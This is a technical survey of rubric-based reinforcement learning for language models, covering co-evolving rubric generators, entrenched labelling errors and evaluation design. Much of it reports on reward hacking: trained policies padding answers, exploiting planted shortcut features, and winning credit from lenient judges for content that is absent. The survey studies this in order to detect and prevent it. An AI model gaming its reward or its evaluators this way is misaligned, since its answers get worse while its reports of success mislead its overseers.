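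The trained rubrics were better at telling better answers from worse ones. With Qwen3-8B as judge, they raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 39.7% to 62.4%. On pairs of HealthBench answers, with the small judge, they agreed with physicians' rubrics 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained generator, which is still not far above chance.

The benefit to the policy is less convincing. The third column below leaves out the two programming tests from the average, and the last column gives scores on AlpacaEval, the suite's test of open-ended writing:

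| Source of the rubrics | All 12 benchmarks | Without programming | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 66.7 | 67.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 67.5 | 67.8 | 45.9 |
| Generator trained first, then frozen | 68.3 | 67.2 | 35.1 |
| EvoLM | 69.3 | 67.7 | 42.2 |

EvoLM's entire lead over the untrained Qwen3-8B comes from programming, and EvoLM did worse than both prompted generators on open-ended writing. The best policy scored 69.5 and came from a variant with a simpler reward, even though only 23% of that variant's rubrics had a valid format by the end of training. Better rubrics therefore did not reliably lead to a better policy in these experiments.

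### RACE: letting the rewards decide when to train the generator

EvoLM switches roles every 50 steps, whether or not its rubrics still separate answers. Chen and colleagues designed RACE to make that decision from the rewards. It uses the same models and training prompts as EvoLM, but sorts every group of eight rollouts before the policy learns from it:

| Type of group | How RACE recognises it | What happens |
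|---|---|---|
| Informative | Rewards vary | The policy trains on it |
| Too similar | Rewards barely vary, and neither do the answers | RACE skips it |
| Poorly separated by the rubric | Rewards barely vary, but the answers do | The policy skips it, and RACE stores two of the answers for the generator |

RACE initially treats rewards as barely varying if their standard deviation is at most 0.03 or if at least 70% of the pairs in the group are tied. The second test can discard useful groups. If seven answers tie and one makes a serious mistake, 21 of the 28 pairs (75%) are tied, so the group is skipped and the policy doesn't learn from the mistake. RACE later adjusts both thresholds to keep the share of skipped groups near 20%, so it could stop skipping such groups.

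**Choosing the pair.** From each poorly separated group, RACE stores the answers with the highest and lowest scores under the current rubric and treats the higher-scoring one as better. The equation for this step is evidently misprinted, because it uses "arg min" for both answers, which would make the lowest-scoring answer the better one and the second lowest the worse one. The paper's algorithm uses "arg max" for the better answer, which fits the rest of the method.

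**Switching roles.** A group counts as saturated if its rewards are high and have a standard deviation of at most 0.06. When a running average of the share of saturated groups reaches 40%, policy training pauses and generator training begins. Generator training ends when the generator's average reward over five steps is at most 0.005 higher than over the previous five. RACE adjusts these limits too, with a target of about 25 policy steps and 12 generator steps at a time.

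**Rewarding the generator.** The generator writes eight new rubrics for each stored prompt, and the judge scores the stored pair under each. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two answers under the old rubric and $m$ the gap under a new one, the reward is

$$\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

Suppose the old scores for two answers were 0.90 and 0.88. A new rubric earns 0.4 if it keeps the gap at 0.02, 1 if it widens the gap to 0.05 or more, and −1 if it puts the lower-scored answer ahead by 0.05 or more. Widening a very small gap therefore increases the reward until the gap reaches 0.05. If the old gap was already larger than 0.05, a new rubric earns 1 by matching it.

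After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, and scored higher on all eight. The largest gains were 4.7 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 3.3 on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Groups with identical rewards became more common late in training under fixed alternation, but not under RACE.

RACE used 200 generator updates, while EvoLM used 500. Each policy update takes 512 judge calls and each generator update takes 1,024, so RACE needed about 461,000 calls in total and EvoLM about 768,000. RACE also reused stored answers, but EvoLM had to sample new ones for its pairs.

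The gain in policy quality depends on several settings. The average fell to 71.3 with a fixed schedule of 50 steps for each role, and to 70.8 without skipping uninformative groups. Aiming for shorter phases of 10 and 5 steps gave 71.4, which nearly eliminated the advantage over EvoLM. The results for RACE are averages of three runs, but those for EvoLM come from its own paper. None of the eight benchmarks tests open-ended writing, even though that is the main reason for using rubrics.

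RACE's rubrics scored 49.2% on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's. On JudgeBench, Chen and colleagues report 35.0% for RACE and 32.2% for EvoLM. But Li and colleagues had reported 44.4% for EvoLM with the same judge, so the JudgeBench comparison is weak evidence that RACE's rubrics are better.

### EvoRubrics: updating both models at every step

*EvoRubrics* removes separate phases altogether. The policy and the generator are two small sets of added weights on one base model. At each step, the policy writes several answers and the generator several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score over the rubrics, which makes it less dependent on one bad rubric. A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts:

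- *Discrimination*: the standard deviation of its scores over the answers.
- *Diversity*: how much its criteria differ in meaning, according to an embedding model.
- *Alignment*: how closely it resembles an existing rubric for the prompt, as rated by the judge.
- *Constructiveness*: how much the policy's answers improve, according to the existing rubric, after the policy revises them using the new one.

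The last two parts tie the generator to an outside standard, which in the experiments came from physicians' rubrics for 4,000 HealthBench prompts. A second version removes this standard by dropping alignment and measuring improvement with the new rubric itself. A rubric therefore gets a higher reward if its criteria are easy to satisfy during revision.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on held-out HealthBench prompts, on another set of medical questions, and on FollowBench, a test of following instructions:

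| Training | HealthBench Hard | Other medical questions | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 47.8% |
| Imitating a stronger model (starting point for the rest) | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics without an anchor | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| EvoRubrics with physicians' rubrics as anchor | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |

Without an anchor, EvoRubrics improved on HealthBench but got worse on the other medical questions and on FollowBench. The missing anchor explains only part of this decline, since imitation had already lowered both scores and training on the physicians' fixed rubrics lowered them further. But only the anchored version recovered the losses from imitation and outperformed the untrained model.

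Removing parts of the generator's reward, or freezing the generator, reduced the HealthBench score to between 29.1% and 34.5%. Even the frozen generator beat the physicians' fixed rubrics, so part of the advantage did not come from training the generator. It may have come from averaging over several rubrics. With Qwen3-8B, the gain over fixed rubrics was smaller (42.3% versus 38.3%). Each experiment was run only once.

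### SibylSense: learning a memory instead of new weights

*SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and gives it a memory of criteria that have worked before. The method starts with a few expert answers, eight in the experiments, and four language model answers to each of the same prompts. A criterion's score is the expert answer's mark minus the average mark of the four model answers. For example, a criterion met by the expert answer and one of the four model answers scores $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$.

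At first the generator sees the expert answers. After one pass through the eight prompts, it has to write criteria from the other answers and its memory, because most prompts will have no expert answer. The system sorts stored criteria into categories and shows the generator the best ones from each, so that one successful category doesn't crowd out the rest.

Once scores stop improving, the researchers train a policy on the resulting rubrics. As the policy learns to meet the criteria, its answers get closer to the expert ones. These new answers then replace the old ones, so the generator has to find the differences that remain.

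One medical case shows both the benefit and a weakness of this approach. A patient had had stroke symptoms for five hours, and the expert answer recommended removing the clot mechanically. Before the new answers were added, some of the highest-scoring criteria concerned format, such as avoiding markdown and using a single paragraph, and scored up to 1.0 because the expert answers happened to be written that way. The trained policy's more detailed answer led to a more useful criterion being added to the memory, which was to explain why the recommended treatment is better than the alternatives.

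The researchers then used each source of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B and measured how often the result beat the untrained model:

| Source of the rubrics | Medical questions | Government report summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics supplied with the data set | 49.6% | – |
| Generator shown a few examples | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| Generator with memory | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| Generator with memory and refreshed answers | 60.6% | 52.9% |

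Refreshing the answers helped with medical questions but made almost no difference to summaries. The judge that picked the winners used the expert answer as its standard, so some of the gain may come from matching the experts' style.

### Can training entrench an error?

RACE stores a pair of answers when the current rubric barely separates the group they came from, then uses that same rubric to label which of the two is better. If the label is wrong, the generator learns to write rubrics that favor the worse answer by a wider margin.

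Suppose a rubric for the antibiotics question gives 19 points for things that all eight answers do and 1 point for exceeding 300 words. The four long answers score 1.00 and the four short ones 0.95. The standard deviation is 0.025, so RACE attributes the small spread to the rubric and stores a long answer as better than a short one. By the original quality tiers, the long answer is better in three of the 16 such pairs, worse in eight and in the same tier in five.

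If RACE stores answer 6 as better than answer 2, a new rubric that rewards naming warning signs reverses the order and receives −1, while one that gives more weight to length keeps the order and receives +1.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of stored pairs that the old rubric ordered correctly, and suppose every new gap is wide enough to earn 1 or −1. A new rubric that always prefers the better answer has an expected reward of

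$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1.$$

A rubric that reproduces the old order gets a reward of 1, while at $q = 0.7$ one that ranks the responses correctly gets only 0.4. Whenever the old rubric makes mistakes, the reward is therefore higher for matching the old order than for matching true quality.

The generator writes each rubric from the prompt alone, so it can't reproduce a random judging error, because it can't know which answer the error favoured. Such errors partly cancel over many pairs, as they do in preference tuning with size labels. But the generator can easily learn a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* raises a similar concern about length and format in methods that add new criteria. Its method only adjusts how strict a criterion is, which limits how far the standard can drift.

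Tied groups are also a problem, because a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer is "better". This may not have happened often, since only 5.2% of cases in the sample that Chen and colleagues analysed had an old gap below 0.025. That figure is surprisingly low, given that about a quarter of all rollout groups had identical rewards.

EvoLM labels the newer answer in each pair as better instead of using the old rubric's scores directly, but the old rubric still influences the ranking. If that rubric rewards length, the policy learns to write longer answers, so the newer answer in each pair will tend to be longer. Training on these pairs can then teach the generator to reward length again. This labelling works only while the policy is actually improving.

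The benchmark results suggest that entrenched errors did not overwhelm training in either system. But most of the benchmarks have known correct answers, and neither paper checked its pairs against an independent ranking. *EvoRubrics* acknowledges that training both roles on one base model may amplify their shared biases.

Outside evidence can break this circle, at a cost that differs greatly between methods:

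| Method | What decides which answer or rubric is better | What the outside evidence costs |
|---|---|---|
| Co-ReAct | Pooled rankings from several leading models | Several model calls for each set of four actions |
| Rubric-ARM | Existing preference labels | A large labelled data set |
| GenRubric | Agreement among its own rubrics, and spread | None during reinforcement learning |
| EvoLM | The age of the answer | None |
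| RACE | The old rubric's scores | None |
| EvoRubrics, anchored | Physicians' rubrics, together with spread and diversity | One expert rubric per training prompt |
| SibylSense | Expert answers | Eight expert answers, plus GPT-4o to mark criteria |

All of these methods also depend on a language model to apply the rubrics, so "none" doesn't mean that no other model is involved. EvoRubrics could use existing rubrics, but 4,000 new ones would cost about $700,000 at the price paid for LexRubric. SibylSense needs far less expert work, but eight answers can easily share a style unrelated to quality.

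A cheaper safeguard for EvoLM or RACE would be to have people rank a random sample of the stored pairs without seeing the system's labels. A sample of 200 pairs would be enough to estimate the share in the right order to within about seven percentage points. Repeating this during training would show whether the order was becoming less reliable. Comparing the length and format of the wrongly ordered answers could reveal a consistent bias before the generator had learned much of it.

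## Do learned criteria reward real quality?

A criterion can separate good answers from poor ones in a fixed sample and stop doing so once training rewards it. Answer length shows how. Suppose that half the answers in some sample are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones exceed 300 words, because writers who know more have more to say. The separation is +0.5, and a long answer is good with probability

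$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.3} = 73\%.$$

Training now rewards length. A policy could exceed 300 words by including more useful information, but padding is much easier. If it pads every answer, good and poor answers all pass, so the separation falls to 0 and a long answer has the same 50% chance of being good as any other. If the padding also makes the advice harder to find, answers get worse while the reward rises.

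Longer answers in the sample really were better, but knowledge caused both the length and the quality, and rewarding length increases only length. Testing the criterion on fresh answers from the same untrained model can't reveal this problem, because length and quality will still be associated in them. Finding it requires considering the easiest way to meet the criterion. The easiest way to meet "names warning signs that need a doctor" is to name some, which achieves most of what the criterion is for.

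In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of padding when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the average answer grew from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. A length penalty brought it down to 1,815, and the score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts rose from 0.296 to 0.314. So the extra text did not improve the benchmark score, although a length cap cut off some of the longer answers and may have lowered their scores.

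### Which shortcuts a policy finds first

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted shortcuts in the reward. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

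Over the first 60 steps, before any policy had started doing this, they measured whether the feature accompanied success on the task. Their measure was the odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. These are the results for the instruction-following runs:

| Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
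|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Three runs on health questions had the same pattern: the policy found the shortcut at step 460 when the odds ratio was 0.57, but at step 68 when it was 1.02. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature which often occurs in successful answers spreads along with them. This is a problem for selection by separation, which picks out such features. But the highest odds ratio in the experiment was 1.09, whereas length in the sample above would have an odds ratio of 9.3. The experiment therefore shows that policies are slow to find shortcuts that are negatively associated with success, but gives only weak evidence about shortcuts that are strongly associated with it.

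### When the judge gives credit too easily

Ordinary judges have weaknesses that no one deliberately introduced. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judge errors from gaps in the rubric. A judge makes an error when it marks an unmet criterion as met. A rubric has a gap when it leaves out something important, so the judge can mark every criterion correctly and still favour a worse answer.

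To measure judge errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics from RubricHub, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of three leading models that took no part in training marked the same answers on the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

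| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the new credit late in training was undeserved. Some of the rise in undeserved credit might have happened without any new exploit, because once real improvement slows, more of the newly credited criteria are ones on which the judge gives inconsistent verdicts. But the policy also got worse. Its HealthBench score fell from a peak of 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in undeserved credit with the weaker judge.

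Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these errors into three kinds. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the answer had only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic or named a related concept, but did not make the required point. Both judges made the three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, though the weaker judge made about seven times as many errors. Some of the errors are partly due to how the rubric is written, since the first kind can't occur when a criterion has only one requirement.

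*MetaRubric* looks at the extreme case, in which the judge gives credit for content that is absent. In its example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires asking where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To measure how common this is, *MetaRubric* used GPT-5.5 to edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. One edit deleted everything the criterion required, and a control edit deleted only generic statements.

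| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

These figures are alarming even if some edits left traces of the required content. As one would expect from them, training Qwen3-8B with either judge raised its reward but lowered its score from three stricter judges on held-out prompts. Those three credited a criterion only if they all agreed it was met, which lowers the score throughout training but can't by itself explain a decline. The score fell even though physicians had written the criteria.

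The proposed fix has the judge give each criterion three marks, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest. The method also revises and reweights criteria between stages of training. With Qwen3-4B, it raised the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, from 10.6 under ordinary GRPO to 13.0. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. Dr. GRPO, a simple variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 without any of these changes. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence that the method fixes the problem is considerably weaker than the evidence that the problem exists.

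### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge can't score qualities that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy's answers before and after medical training that used the stronger judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when judging without one.

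The ratings made without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. Completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. Answers met 27.6% of the criteria for including something at the start of training and 42.5% at the end, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

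The comparison without a rubric was not entirely neutral, though, because the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer and to tie the correctness rating to the number of errors. As answers met more presence criteria, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect did not. Longer answers may therefore have had more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Even so, all three judges rated the trained policy's answers lower overall.

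Most RubricHub criteria come from prompts and reference answers, with a late step that compares two strong answers. Criteria learned by comparing better answers with worse ones could contain more penalties, since the generator is given answers with actual faults. This is plausible because Tian and colleagues got their best results from criteria aimed at flaws. However, Mahmoud and colleagues did not test rubrics of that kind.

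*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up scores across criteria. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had written by consensus, which training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

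Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the physicians' score only to 27.1. Keeping the criteria word for word, but giving credit for a group of them only if the answer met them all, raised it to 34.9. Having the judge score the whole list at once raised it to 36.7. The padding here was thus mostly a symptom of adding up criteria. A shorter limit cut the text, but the sum still rewarded every easy extra point. All three scores remained far below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up criteria explains only part of the loss.

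### Using judges' doubts and disagreements

The choice of judge affects the trained policy even when the rubrics stay the same. In *Judging the Judges*, policies trained with five different judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues therefore tried combining two judges in ways that account for each judge's confidence and whether the two agree.

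Each judge reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 5. The system also reads the probability the judge gave to each possible rating. It takes the mean $E$ and the variance $V$ of these probabilities and gives the judge's rating a weight of $1/(1+V)$. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is evenly split between 2 and 4. The second has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, so the combined rating is

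$$\frac{1 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 3}{1 + 0.5} = 3.67,$$

instead of the plain average of 3.5. If the two ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the system replaces that rollout's reward with the average of the undisputed ones in its group, so it has no effect on the update. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, the HealthBench scores were:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Better of the two judges alone | 0.339 |
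| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Both, averaged, without disputed rollouts | 0.295 |
| Both, weighted by confidence, without disputed rollouts | 0.364 |

Oddly, the combination did best even though each part on its own did worse than a single judge. The score was also sensitive to the threshold. On validation prompts, it was 0.235 with a threshold of 25% of the scale, which is below the untrained model, 0.365 with 30%, and 0.337 with 35%. These differences may well reflect chance variation between training runs. On GPQA-Diamond, with five runs per condition, the combination's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

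Disagreement in these experiments mostly meant that one judge was too lenient. In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the disputed rollouts. One rubric required the answer to state that no one should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the answer concluded that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Dropping this rollout prevents an undeserved reward but also means training doesn't discourage the answer. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct rating either, since different judges tend to make the same kinds of error.

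### Concentrating the pressure or spreading it

Selecting the most discriminating criteria makes the reward depend on fewer of them, so a loophole in any one has a larger effect on the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead hide a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always leaving at least three, and score all rollouts in a group on the rest. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking as overfitting to a single fixed rubric, and random hiding is an easy way to vary the rubric.

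Let $w_k$ be a criterion's weight and $\delta_k$ the difference between an answer's mark on it and the group's average mark. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the answer's lead over its group has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

The factor $1-f$ applies to every answer equally, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove it. The remaining effect of hiding criteria is noise, which is greatest when a lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of six. With half the criteria hidden, both leads average 3 points, but their standard deviations are 3 and 1.2. The first lead disappears at half of all steps, and the second at one step in 64. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and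 do not claim to have established the mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to prompts from other benchmarks. Without hiding, the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores, with averages over steps 400 to 600 in the last three columns:

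| Policy and test | Peak, nothing hidden | Late, nothing hidden | Late, 30% hidden | Late, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding criteria helped late in training in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. But in every row, the peak score without hiding is higher than either late score with hiding. Stopping at the peak would therefore have worked better than hiding criteria and continuing to train. Hiding is most useful to someone who can't use a second judge to find the peak, though it only slows the decline.

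Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. In the antibiotics rubric, B and E both reward warning signs. If each is hidden independently half the time, both are hidden at only a quarter of the steps. Hiding similar criteria together removes the whole reward for warning signs at half the steps. This version scored higher than independent hiding in both domains and at all three model sizes.

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the choice between concentrating and spreading. They tested POW3R, which shifts weight towards criteria whose marks vary most, on the medical task with the 8-billion-parameter model. Its late score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights and 30.1 with half the criteria hidden. A likely reason is that POW3R raises the reward for a trick that earns undeserved credit while the trick is spreading through the rollouts. Marks vary most when about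 half the rollouts meet a criterion, and a spreading trick passes through that stage.

Three of POW3R's inventors, including its lead author, also worked on *Rubric Dropout*, which makes it less likely that POW3R was run carelessly, as rival methods often are. The result still comes from only one run in one domain, at POW3R's default settings. It doesn't contradict POW3R's earlier gains, since those were mostly in rubric scores, which can rise while answers get worse. Because POW3R responds to spread, the result also provides little evidence about criteria selected by how well they separate responses in line with an outside ranking.

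The evidence slightly favours spreading optimization pressure across criteria in long training runs with a weak judge. The case for favouring discriminating criteria is stronger in short runs, because varied rewards speed up early learning and POW3R's best checkpoint was about as good as that of fixed weights (31.0 versus 31.2). An obvious combination to test is favouring discriminating criteria early in a run and starting to hide some of them later.

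### What a person can see by reading the criteria

A written rubric lets a person object before training starts. How much this helps depends on the error:

| Error | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| A criterion rewards length or a teacher's style | Reading the criterion |
| A criterion requires a wrong fact or dose | Reading by someone who knows the subject |
| Criteria repeat or contradict each other | Reading the whole rubric |
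| Nearly all the weight rewards adding content | Sorting the criteria and adding up their weights |
| The judge credits content that is absent | Comparing its marks with the answers |
| Easy criteria make up for a missed critical one | Editing answers and scoring them again |
| The policy develops a fault that no criterion covers | Reading the trained policy's answers |

Reading a criterion works best for finding errors in what it demands, and is much less useful for predicting what a judge will accept. "Asks where the patient lives," for example, seems fine when read. The unrelated Python code in DR Tulu's literature survey is an even clearer example, because no one could have predicted it from the rubric.

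Editing a model's answers and measuring how the reward changes can reveal, without any training, some incentives that are hard to see in the text of the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. One person could find this in an afternoon. *RubricArmor* (2026) also intervenes before training, by repairing defects in the rubric.

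The evidence on whether people can read a rubric and foresee how a policy will exploit it is indirect. Gaebler and colleagues found and reversed a reward for sycophancy, but they spotted it from a fitted weight rather than the wording of a criterion. Similarly, the LexRubric team found out which of its experts' rubrics were weak by using them to score answers. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, medical and science experts marked whether answers met about 3,200 criteria in each field, which tests the judges rather than a reader's ability to foresee exploitation. A direct study would show people a rubric, ask them to predict how a policy will exploit it, and compare their predictions with the trained policy's answers.

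A standard accuracy check may reveal little about how well a judge will work in training. Measured against the medical experts' marks, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 score of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2, where 100 is perfect agreement. Despite this small gap, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge began to decline, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. Training against a judge leads the policy to produce more of the answers that the judge wrongly rewards.

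Criteria that change during training are even harder to oversee. *MetaRubric* revised 45% of its HealthBench criteria at least once, and retraining Qwen3-4B with only the final rubric recovered 5% of the improvement on HealthBench-Hard. Someone who approved only the final rubric would have seen little of what shaped the policy. If the generator also learns from the old rubric's scores, an entrenched error could reappear in many criteria that look reasonable.

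### What a sound evaluation needs

Testing on fresh prompts can reveal differences and declines that the reward on training prompts hides. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training reward averaged between 97.6% and 98.0% late in all three of the main 8-billion-parameter medical runs, while scores on outside prompts differed by up to 2 points and had already begun to fall. Benchmarks can also overlap with training data, so Yang and colleagues used only the 368 ResearchQA validation prompts that did not appear in their training data.

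Policies learn the preferences of the judge used to train them, so that judge may overrate them. Liu and colleagues first graded all their policies with GPT-4o-mini, which had also been used to train some of them. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 33.9, and the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33.8. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, graded the same answers, the first policy scored 30.8 and the second 33.2. The two had appeared tied because GPT-4o-mini was grading a policy it had helped train. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem in *Chasing the Tail*, where the same model wrote the rubrics and picked the winners.

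The test criteria should stay fixed, be kept out of the reward, and differ in kind from the training criteria. The policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* improved on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, and only the physicians' consensus criteria showed that it had got worse. A comparison without a rubric is a further check, provided its instructions don't favour short or long answers.

The timing of the evaluation also matters, because a single test at the end would have missed the peak in most of these runs. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o-mini's score, by contrast, kept rising until the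 end or close to it.

**Human comparison.** Model judges can share errors, so people should compare answers from the new and old policies without knowing which is which. The studies here fail to meet this standard more often than any other. Yang and colleagues collected no human data, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves human studies to future work, and Mahmoud and colleagues had experts mark answers from GPT-4 models instead of the trained policies. Tian and colleagues did run a blind comparison, with 60 pairs of video scripts, which is enough to detect a large preference but not a small one. An 80% chance of detecting a preference requires about 190 comparisons with a clear winner if the better policy wins 60% of the time, and about 780 if it wins 55% of the time. In medicine or law the readers also have to be experts, because a long, confident answer may impress a lay reader as much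 as it does a weak model judge.
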